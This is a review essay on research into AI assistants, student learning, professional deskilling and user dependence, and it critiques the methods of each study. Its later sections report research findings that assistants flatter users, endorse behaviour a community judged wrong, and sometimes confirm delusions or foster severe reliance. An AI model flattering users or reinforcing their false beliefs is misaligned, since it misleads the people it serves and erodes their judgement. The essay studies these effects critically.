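In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment website, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another website and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools or search for answers, but such instructions evidently don't stop everyone. Cheating in the test could bias Liu and colleagues' estimates in either direction, depending on which group cheated more.

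### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

The drop does not appear in several experiments from 2026. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, with or without an assistant, and then played alone. The assisted group held 0.25 more discs per unaided game, a difference that chance could easily produce (d = 0.08). The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.35. A loss as large as the one in reading is therefore unlikely in this game, but a loss the size of Experiment 2's is at the very edge of that range. People who did better with AI tended to do worse without it.

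Wu and colleagues found that in the final round of puzzles, people who had been offered cheap help placed as many objects correctly as everyone else, but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help available. About 40% of the participants who could ask for help never did, which would dilute any effect.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, paid people for performance, as Wu and colleagues did. Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose, and the best performers earned gift cards worth about 15 hours at the minimum wage. After the assistant was removed, people who had used it did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). But in the follow-up, participants explained and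 recalled the case they had just worked on instead of diagnosing a new one, so it tested whether they had taken in the assistant's analysis more than whether they could produce their own.

The clearest gain comes from a college laboratory experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT, and they scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other students on a closed test straight afterwards. Some students broke the test rules, and excluding them lowers the estimate to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identify them. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the advantage was 0.21, though the margin of error just includes zero.

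The conditions differ from those of the fraction experiments in ways that plausibly matter. The students were learning unfamiliar facts, which an assistant can explain, whereas someone who already knows how to divide fractions mainly needs practice. The students also had little to gain by finishing early, and right answers earned them lottery tickets. Both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes, but students with ChatGPT spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. In an online study with flat pay, participants can use the time an assistant saves for something else.

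Payment could explain the whole disagreement, but the evidence is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them rely less on AI advice, so unpaid studies may exaggerate how readily people take what an assistant offers. But when Maier and colleagues awarded 10 points for a correct answer reached with little or no help and only 1 for an answer taken whole, this changed neither how often people took answers nor how they did in the test. Earning points during practice is different, though, from earning money for correct test answers. Repeating the fraction experiment and paying a random half of each group for every correct test answer would show how much of the gap people can close by trying harder.

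## Learning and professional skill over months and years

Most experiments that take an assistant away do so within an hour or two, so they can't show how a year of use affects people. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began using ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers. He says in FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* that after several months he realised "that I cannot write anymore", and he stopped using ChatGPT for writing. If his impression is right, this was deskilling, because he could write before.

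A 13-year-old who has a chatbot do all her homework on quadratic equations in the month her class first studies them never learns to solve them, rather than losing a skill she already had.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The largest study of long-term use so far is about students like her. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of school records, ending in June 2025, for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. The students attended nine schools in a county in central China where GDP per head is just under $6,000. The local education bureau supplied monthly closed-book exam results and weekly homework scores. Students opened and submitted the homework on a digital platform that recorded how long they took.

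In June 2025, the bureau also asked students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in September 2022, and about 80% had by the time of the survey. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Nobody assigned students to use AI, but they started in different months, which economists call staggered adoption. This allowed Strömberg and colleagues to use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a student starts using AI in January, and her average exam score falls from 100 in December to 81 in June. Over the same months, a student who never uses AI goes from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

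effect = (81 − 100) − (101 − 100) = −20

Comparing each student with her own earlier score removes lasting differences between students, such as ability. Subtracting the other student's change removes anything that affected both, such as an easier exam. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used AI.

Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison for each starting month and averaged the results. They scaled the scores so that 100 is the average for students who had not yet started using AI.

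| Outcome | Estimated change | Time since starting to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | 64 minutes to about 45 | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

The entrance-exam figures apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years. Few students had used it that long, because use stayed low throughout 2023. Among all students who had started using AI by June 2025, the average loss on each entrance exam was 7%. In the Education Next article *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) presents the 24% and 18% as falls in "overall student performance", which makes the damage sound much more widespread than it was.

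The slower fall in entrance-exam scores is a clue to what went wrong. Monthly exams test what the class has just covered, so a student who has used AI for six months learned nearly all of that material while using it. The entrance exams cover several years of work, including topics she learned before she started. If AI had eroded her old skills, her entrance-exam score should have dropped almost as fast as her monthly scores. The delay suggests that students mostly kept what they already knew and failed to learn new material. (Students also revise harder for entrance exams, which could hide some of the loss for a while.)

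Students who reported using AI for no more than an hour a week lost about 5% on the monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. The losses were greatest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). The top third of students lost more (24%) than the bottom third (16%).

### How large is 1.4 standard deviations?

Strömberg and colleagues also express the 20% fall in monthly exam scores as 1.4 standard deviations, which would be an extraordinarily large effect for education research. Gabriel Demombynes's World Bank article *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* contrasts this drop with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI-based tutoring in Nigeria.

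The 1.4 is a poor basis for comparison because it describes each student's average over seven to nine subjects. Averages are less spread out than the scores that go into them, since a bad result in physics often cancels a good one in history. Dividing by a smaller spread makes the same loss look bigger:

all subjects: 20 ÷ 14.7 = 1.4 standard deviations

mathematics alone: 22 ÷ 26.2 = 0.84 standard deviations

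Most experiments test one subject, so 0.84 is the fairer figure to compare with them. It is still a very large effect, nearly three times the Nigerian gain. Comparing percentages avoids the problem, and the 22% loss in mathematics is not far from the 17% loss in the experiment that the OECD cites.

The amount of shrinkage is itself odd. Strömberg and colleagues note that averaging cuts the spread roughly in half. For k subjects with equal spreads and an average correlation of r between them:

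spread of the average ÷ spread of one subject = √[(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k]

With eight subjects, the ratio is one half only if r is about 0.14. That is surprisingly low, because students who do well in one school subject usually do well in others. Differences in difficulty between teachers' monthly exams could add some noise, but the province-wide entrance exams show a similar pattern. This is a good reason for other researchers to examine the data, although it doesn't reveal any particular error.

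### Students who kept doing their homework

Before AI, students with better homework scores also had better exam scores. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, better homework went with lower exam scores.

Strömberg and colleagues' explanation is that students outsource their homework to AI. They classified users as outsourcing if an assignment took them less than 50 minutes, which was faster than any non-user. After more than five months of use, 81% of users met that definition. Their homework scores were about what Chinese chatbots achieve on similar questions, and their exam scores were very low.

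The remaining users spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework. They did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, but got higher homework scores, so they probably used AI for some of it. Their average exam score before they started using AI was close to everyone else's, so they weren't simply the best students.

Students chose how long to spend on homework, and Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the relation between homework time and exam scores as causal. A student whose parents check on her may spend longer on her homework and also learn more in other ways. The relation therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless to students who spend a long time on their homework. There is also little sign that AI made hard-working students work harder. *the 50 percent problem*, an earlier version of Riley's article, quotes an email in which Strömberg says that only four students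 still spent more than 65 minutes once they had used AI for over five months.

The platform measured the time between opening an assignment and submitting it, which could include time not spent working. A student could get the answers from AI in five minutes, leave the page open, and be counted as a slower user. But such students would lower the slower group's exam scores, so this flaw in the measure can't explain why that group did well.

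Users' exam scores fell by 20%, although they saved only about two to three hours a week, or 5–6% of their total study time once lessons are included. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the drop was so large because homework is unusually valuable, as it makes students retrieve and apply what they have learned. Students who outsourced their weekend homework probably also outsourced smaller weekday tasks that the platform did not time. A student who hasn't practised this week's algebra will also follow less of next week's lesson.

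### Could something other than AI explain the losses?

The study depends on students remembering when they started using AI, in some cases almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but nobody checked whether they did. Scores didn't start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if many students had given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the losses seem to build up more slowly than they did, which may account for part of the six-month decline. Students whose grades had collapsed may also have been more willing to admit to using AI, or may have dated its start to when their grades fell.

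Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, also points out that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote the monthly exams themselves and might have made them easier in classes with many AI users. Strömberg and colleagues therefore looked at exams that were identical across the county, and found a similar loss of about 23%.

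By June 2025, only about one in five students had never used AI, so they might have been unusual. They were slightly more likely to be girls and slightly less likely to have parents in knowledge-intensive jobs. Before the others adopted AI, the two groups' exam scores were within about 0.2% of each other and moved together. Adding students who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group left the estimate at 20%. Non-users' scores were also not reliably related to how many of their classmates used AI.

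Parallel trends before adoption can't rule out a shock that happens at the same time as adoption. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China. The child may turn to a chatbot for homework help and also do worse at school because the parents are gone. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users ever fell by more than 20% over six months, so shocks of that size must be very rare. Demombynes accepts that such shocks could play only a minor role, though the true effect could be somewhat smaller than 20%.

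The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker because each student takes them once or twice, so there is no series of earlier results to check for parallel trends. Strömberg and colleagues instead used monthly exams from before adoption as the baseline. They also found that in June 2022, before these tools were available, future users and non-users had done equally well on the high-school entrance exam.

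The penalty has shrunk over time. Students who had used AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023, but only about 16% lower in June 2025. The penalty also shrank among students who had all started in October 2022, so the change isn't only because different students adopted AI later. Students may have learned to use AI better, or teachers may have adapted. If teachers adapted by writing exams that weak students could pass, the penalty would shrink without anyone learning more.

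The total loss still grew because many more students were using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% by June 2024 and by 9.9% a year later. The data end there, before students had access to today's agents, which can complete an assignment with much less of their involvement.

### Word problems and graphs

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a tutoring program that more than four million students a year use to learn mathematics. The study, which the *PAUSE* paper cites, compared two types of problem rather than users with non-users.

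A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem in ALEKS takes more effort to outsource because she has to read a plot and move objects on the screen. A new curriculum or a weaker group of students should affect both types of problem, but chatbot use should reduce the time students spend on word problems relative to graph problems.

This happened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the relative fall was 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. There was a similar but smaller fall (12%) in unsupervised college placement tests and none in supervised tests, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

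To see what students had learned, Rismanchian and colleagues studied students who retook the placement test after a chance to practise in ALEKS. The program normally picks questions to suit each student, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the one question in 30 that it assigns regardless of the student's performance. This left 6,698 answers from supervised tests. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide margin of error (2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests these odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test.

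FutureEd describes the supervised result as a fall from about 80% right to about 60%, but the researchers' main estimate is a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer. For a student who starts at 80%, that is a loss of about 5 percentage points. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and cutting those by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. A fall to 60% would cut the odds by more than half.

Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and they timed practice in one group of students but took placement test results from another, so they can't show that a particular student had AI do her practice and then failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and Rismanchian has been an intern there. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would affect word problems but not graphs, make practice faster, and change test results in opposite directions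 depending on whether anyone was watching.

It is less clear whether these students lost a skill. Most people entering college have seen word problems at school. Some may have learned to solve them and forgotten, and others may have used chatbots throughout high school and never learned.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Both studies infer the effect of AI from students' own choices. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, instead randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation on an AI or machine learning topic, with or without ChatGPT. They had two weeks. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them to a session without saying what it was for and gave them a 20-question multiple-choice test.

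The students who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% on the test, compared with 68.5% for the others (d = 0.68, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 1.12). Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, but almost the same number dropped out of each group.

Barcaui's experiment can't show that students who used ChatGPT forgot faster, as the paper concludes, because nobody tested them when they finished studying. The paper's forgetting curves are drawn on the assumption that both groups started at 100% on the first day. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

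The test also covered all the topics, although Barcaui assigned each student only one to present. Students heard one another's presentations in groups of eight to ten, so their scores depended partly on how well they listened and how good those presentations were. If classmates in the ChatGPT group gave worse presentations, everyone listening to them would have learned less.

Students with ChatGPT estimated that they spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for students without it. Barcaui reports that adjusting for study time reduced the gap in test scores from 11 points to 6.5, and attributes the remaining gap to shallower learning. This adjustment is doubtful because at least one of the paper's study-time figures must be wrong. The averages and standard deviations imply a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 11, but the paper reports 4.9.

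Study time may also explain why Contractor and Reyes found a small advantage for ChatGPT users a week later. Their students used nearly all of a fixed period, with or without ChatGPT, whereas Barcaui's could stop whenever they felt ready. The Chinese students who kept up their homework hours fit the same pattern. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of study time, which would require randomly assigning both AI access and study hours.

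### Doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), the tumour detection study that Bengio and colleagues cite, is the best-known evidence on professional skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

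Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. After that, doctors had the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
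|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or about six fewer patients in every 100 examined. This is a drop of about a fifth from the original rate, so the usual summary of "about 6%" understates it.

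The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. This 3-point difference could be due to chance. But AI usually raises detection rates, so the drop may also mean that something else changed, such as the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a lower unaided rate, but patients can differ in other ways, such as their reason for having the examination.

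The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the centres carried out 1,382 of the examinations, up from 795 in the first. A doctor with more patients may spend less time on each, so a heavier workload could lower detection both with and without AI, which is the pattern in the table. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if doctors had become worse at spotting whatever the AI missed.

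Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over many hundreds of examinations, so they may just have been looking less carefully on the days when the AI was off. If so, they need a reminder rather than the retraining that a lost skill would require.

Hospitals often adopt new systems at different times, so researchers could use those that have not yet adopted one as the missing control group and apply the difference-in-differences method that Strömberg and colleagues used for students. They could also record how long each examination takes, and follow the doctors for longer to see whether the unaided rate keeps falling or recovers.

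### Why meta-analyses find large gains

Several meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, report large gains in learning from chatbots in education. Much of the disagreement with the studies above comes from differences in what counts as learning. If students use the chatbot while writing their final essay, a meta-analysis that counts the mark as "learning performance" treats the chatbot's ability as the students' own.

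In the Chinese data, AI raised homework scores by 1.9 standard deviations and lowered monthly exam scores by 1.4. A meta-analyst would record one of the largest gains in education research by using the homework scores, or one of the largest losses by using the exam scores. Averaging the two would give a respectable gain of 0.25, even though the students had learned much less.

Adding more studies doesn't fix this, because if fifty experiments all measure assisted performance, averaging them only gives a more precise estimate of how well people do with help. According to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, most research on AI in education consists of experiments that compare a group using the technology with a control group, which meta-analyses then combine and present as a "gold standard". Riley cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education,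 of which only about 20 offered credible evidence of cause and effect.

Riley writes that at least one prominent meta-analysis reporting massive gains was retracted, but only after 400,000 views. However, some tutors that withhold answers have improved unaided scores in controlled experiments, and a meta-analysis that pools them with general-purpose chatbots will also hide the difference between the two. A more useful meta-analysis would separate assisted from unaided results, and same-day tests from tests taken weeks later, but there are so few credible studies that some of these categories would be nearly empty.

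## What dependence on an assistant means and how common it is

Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up. Sina Rismanchian, the doctoral student who felt he could no longer write, may have lost some skill, but he was able to stop using ChatGPT for writing.

People find it hard to stop relying on an assistant for different reasons, which become clear when an office's assistant goes down for a day. A junior programmer with practical dependence can't finish a script because she never learned to write one alone. A manager with habitual dependence keeps opening the chat window before he has thought about what he wants from it. An editor with confidence-based dependence corrects a paragraph as well as ever but won't send it, because she no longer feels her own judgement is enough. A man with emotional dependence, who chats with the assistant every lunchtime, is anxious until it comes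 back. Training would help the programmer but not the editor, who can already edit.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *研究：用户过度依赖ChatGPT可能导致独立思考能力下降* (2026), Zeineb Farhat of the ISC business school in Paris interviewed 45 people in France aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT every day. Some had come to doubt their own decisions, and some felt uneasy when ChatGPT was unavailable. Others used it selectively, for brainstorming, and said they had become more confident and creative. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are or whether ChatGPT caused them.

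### Spectacles and calculators

A short-sighted woman who can't drive without her spectacles depends on them. She puts them on every morning without deciding to, and she would be upset to lose them on holiday. The definition is right to include her, so dependence is not harmful in itself. Hers is harmless because the spectacles don't weaken her eyes, she can replace them in most towns, and they don't influence what she chooses to read.

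Heavy use of a tool doesn't by itself show dependence. An accountant who uses a calculator all day but can still do long division would only work more slowly if the battery died. If he had forgotten long division, he would depend on the calculator, but this would do him little harm, because calculators rarely fail and he could still spot an obvious error, such as £120 for 15% of £80.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They have lost a skill but are no less able to run their lives. On this view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement.

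An AI assistant can take over those skills. The accountant's sense of what answer is plausible helps him catch calculator errors and his own typing mistakes. A student who leaves all her reasoning to an assistant may never develop that sense. The company that runs the assistant can also change or withdraw it, while an optician can't alter or take back spectacles that someone already owns.

### Questionnaires borrowed from addiction research

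Researchers mostly measure dependence by asking people about it. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, and 20 sampled college or university students. The studies often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, and several never defined them. One study that was meant to be about reliance was actually about emotional bonding.

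The 22-item AIDep-22 scale covers four dimensions of dependence, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives sample items. "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" measures emotional dependence. "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" counts as cognitive dependence, though it is close to the manager's habit. The other dimensions are loss of control and functional dependence, in which students hand over most of their academic tasks. A nine-item version in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* also covers feeling less confident without confirmation from AI, which is the editor's difficulty.

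Other scales come more directly from addiction research. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* defines dependency as reliance "rather than pathological addiction", but adapts its items from the Internet Addiction Test. The Generative AI Dependency Scale draws on behavioural addiction theory, according to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, although its developers left out tolerance, the need for more and more to get the same effect. One item on the scale, quoted in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, is "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI."

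The short-sighted woman would agree with that item if it were about her spectacles, and most people would agree if it were about their internet connection. The item on functional dependence has a different weakness. It describes handing tasks to AI because AI does them faster and better, which may be true, and a student can agree with it while still being able to do the tasks herself. To measure practical dependence, researchers have to test what people can do without the assistant.

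Addiction researchers have questioned the term "ChatGPT addiction", as *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* discusses. In *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) would reserve addiction-like labels for severe cases, in which people lose control of their use, feel something like withdrawal and suffer lasting consequences. They treat AI dependency as a research concept, not a diagnosis, and found no agreement on which scale to use or what score counts as dependence.

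A survey can't measure what share of people are dependent without a threshold for dependence. In recent Chinese surveys cited by He and colleagues, 65.9% of college students turned to AI first, without thinking about it, when they met a problem, and 47.1% felt they relied on it to some degree. The first figure describes a habit and the second a self-assessment, and neither shows how many of these students would struggle to stop using AI.

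### Usage records and withdrawal

Usage logs show how often people open an assistant without relying on their own estimates, but frequent use does not always mean dependence. Frequency of use is also more closely related to some forms of dependence than others. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) separates instrumental dependency, on help with tasks, from relationship dependency. People who used language models several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than people who used them less than daily, but the two groups did not differ on relationship dependency.

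In a withdrawal study, researchers take the assistant away and record what happens. The experiments on fractions, reading and programming used this design, but they measured performance and, in some cases, persistence, so they provide little evidence about emotional dependence.

The best-known evidence on emotional withdrawal comes from users of Replika, a companion chatbot app, after the company removed its erotic role-play feature. Researchers studied reactions on a Reddit forum, where the most upset users were probably the most likely to post. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the users' grief, anger and distress to withdrawal, but notes that this may not amount to a diagnosable condition. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support, and that removing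 it suddenly may also be a consumer protection issue.

A more informative study would pay a random half of regular users to go without their assistant for two weeks. Researchers could then see whose work suffered, who started using it again early, and whether any distress faded.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each participant one of three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The four outcomes were loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

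The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of voice with text has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so a large difference between them is unlikely. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, it could test whether some ways of talking to one create more dependence than others, but not whether four weeks with a chatbot creates dependence at all.

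Fang and colleagues also report that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. The extra time was not randomly assigned, so this result doesn't show that it caused the worse outcomes. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot longer because they were lonely. According to 404 Media, a separate twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people found that increased chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and that isolation predicted more chatbot use to a similar degree. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign people different numbers of minutes a day.

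### Warm assistants and repeated exposure

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the assistant's warmth instead. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model, to create five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, and the warmest joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics.

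In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness about the conversations ending, which the researchers call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

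Attachment peaked at about +0.5 on a warmth scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at +0.28.

After a month of conversations, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. The researchers ran the same test on 1,506 other people who had talked to the assistant only once, a month earlier. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in the first group, which implies that about 28% of the second group did so. That lower rate is a useful estimate of how many people say goodbye out of ordinary politeness. However, the comparison was not randomised, and warm versions of the assistant did not reliably get more goodbyes than cold ones overall.

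Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the assistant more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They found it in 23% of participants, but this is a poor estimate of how many became dependent. They measured wanting as sadness about the conversations ending, which tended to rise as the study neared its end, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly could easily fit the pattern.

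The effect of warmth is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Working back from the published odds ratio gives rates of roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it anyway. The effect was larger for people who had a warm version and also discussed personal matters, with one more in every 11 showing the pattern.

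Four weeks of warm conversation with an assistant had no detectable benefit for people's mental health or social lives. The researchers fixed the schedule of conversations, so it is unknown whether warm conversation would lead people to use an assistant more.

### Flattery and the wish to return

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

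Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat.

After the live chat, people who had used the flattering assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had used the critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, flattery raised ratings of quality by 9–15% and trust by 6–9%. In the live chat, it also raised willingness to return for similar advice by 13%, or 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

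Cheng and colleagues reported two of these experiments in an October 2025 preprint. The published article adds one in which some participants believed that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more, but flattery changed both groups' judgement of the dispute by about the same amount.

The title's claim that flattery "promotes dependence" goes further than the experiments. The researchers recorded participants' intentions after a single exchange and didn't follow them to see whether they came back or found it hard to stay away. People can intend to use an assistant again because they enjoyed it, without depending on it. The study also had no neutral assistant for comparison, so some of the 13% may come from criticism driving people away. The experiments do show that trust can rise while the quality of advice falls. Over many conversations, this could affect beliefs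 in ways that researchers have since modelled.

### What real conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for dependence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One language model discarded conversations with little relevance, including purely technical ones. A second rated the risk, from none to severe, that users in the remaining conversations were ceding their beliefs, values or decisions to Claude. It also checked for signs of reliance, such as distress at being without Claude.

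In a severe case involving beliefs, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. For values, a user might trust only Claude's view of right and wrong, and for decisions, might let Claude make most of them. Some people with severe reliance asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
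|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The ratings are approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet that standard. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of distorted beliefs as severe, that error alone would raise the count of severe cases to about 50% above the true number.

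The method also misses some forms of dependence almost entirely. A programmer who can't work without Claude has technical conversations, which the first model discards, and people who use Claude out of habit rarely say so. The last row of the table therefore mostly counts people who tell Claude that they need it.

A low rate can still mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. At a rate of 1 in 2,500, about 40,000 a day would show severe reliance.

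It is harder to estimate the share of users affected than the share of conversations. Suppose a million users each have 100 conversations in a month, and 1 in 2,500 conversations, or 40,000 in total, shows severe reliance. If each of those comes from a different person, 4% of users are affected. If the affected users show severe reliance in every conversation, there are only 400 of them, or 0.04% of users. Sharma and colleagues could not link conversations from the same user, so their data can't narrow this range.

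The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or decisions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This fits the experiments on flattery, although people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its values, against their own. This is partly true by definition, because the model identified these cases by signs of regret, such as users writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

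In the main sample, about 1 conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 1 in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds. For example, a man who sends his sister an angry message that Claude wrote and later regrets it appears in the data only if he returns to the same conversation and says so.

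In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have nobody else to turn to. The logs also can't show whether the isolation or the reliance came first. Some of these people may have dropped their friends because Claude was easier company, and others may have started talking to Claude because they had no friends left. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and ask about their lives outside the chat.

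## Assistant behaviours that lessen or worsen the effects

If people learn less with an assistant because it does the work they would have learned from, an assistant that leaves that work to them should do less harm. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same language model with different instructions, so that everyone has help but only one group can get an answer just by asking. In the fraction experiments, people who asked for hints scored better, but this is weaker evidence because they chose how to use the assistant.

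### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

The 48% gain and 17% loss that the OECD cites come from an experiment of this kind. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of a maths assistant on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Both versions ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems that closely matched the practice ones. Practice and exam marks both counted towards their grades, so these students, unlike the participants in the fraction experiments, had a good reason to try once they no longer had the assistant.

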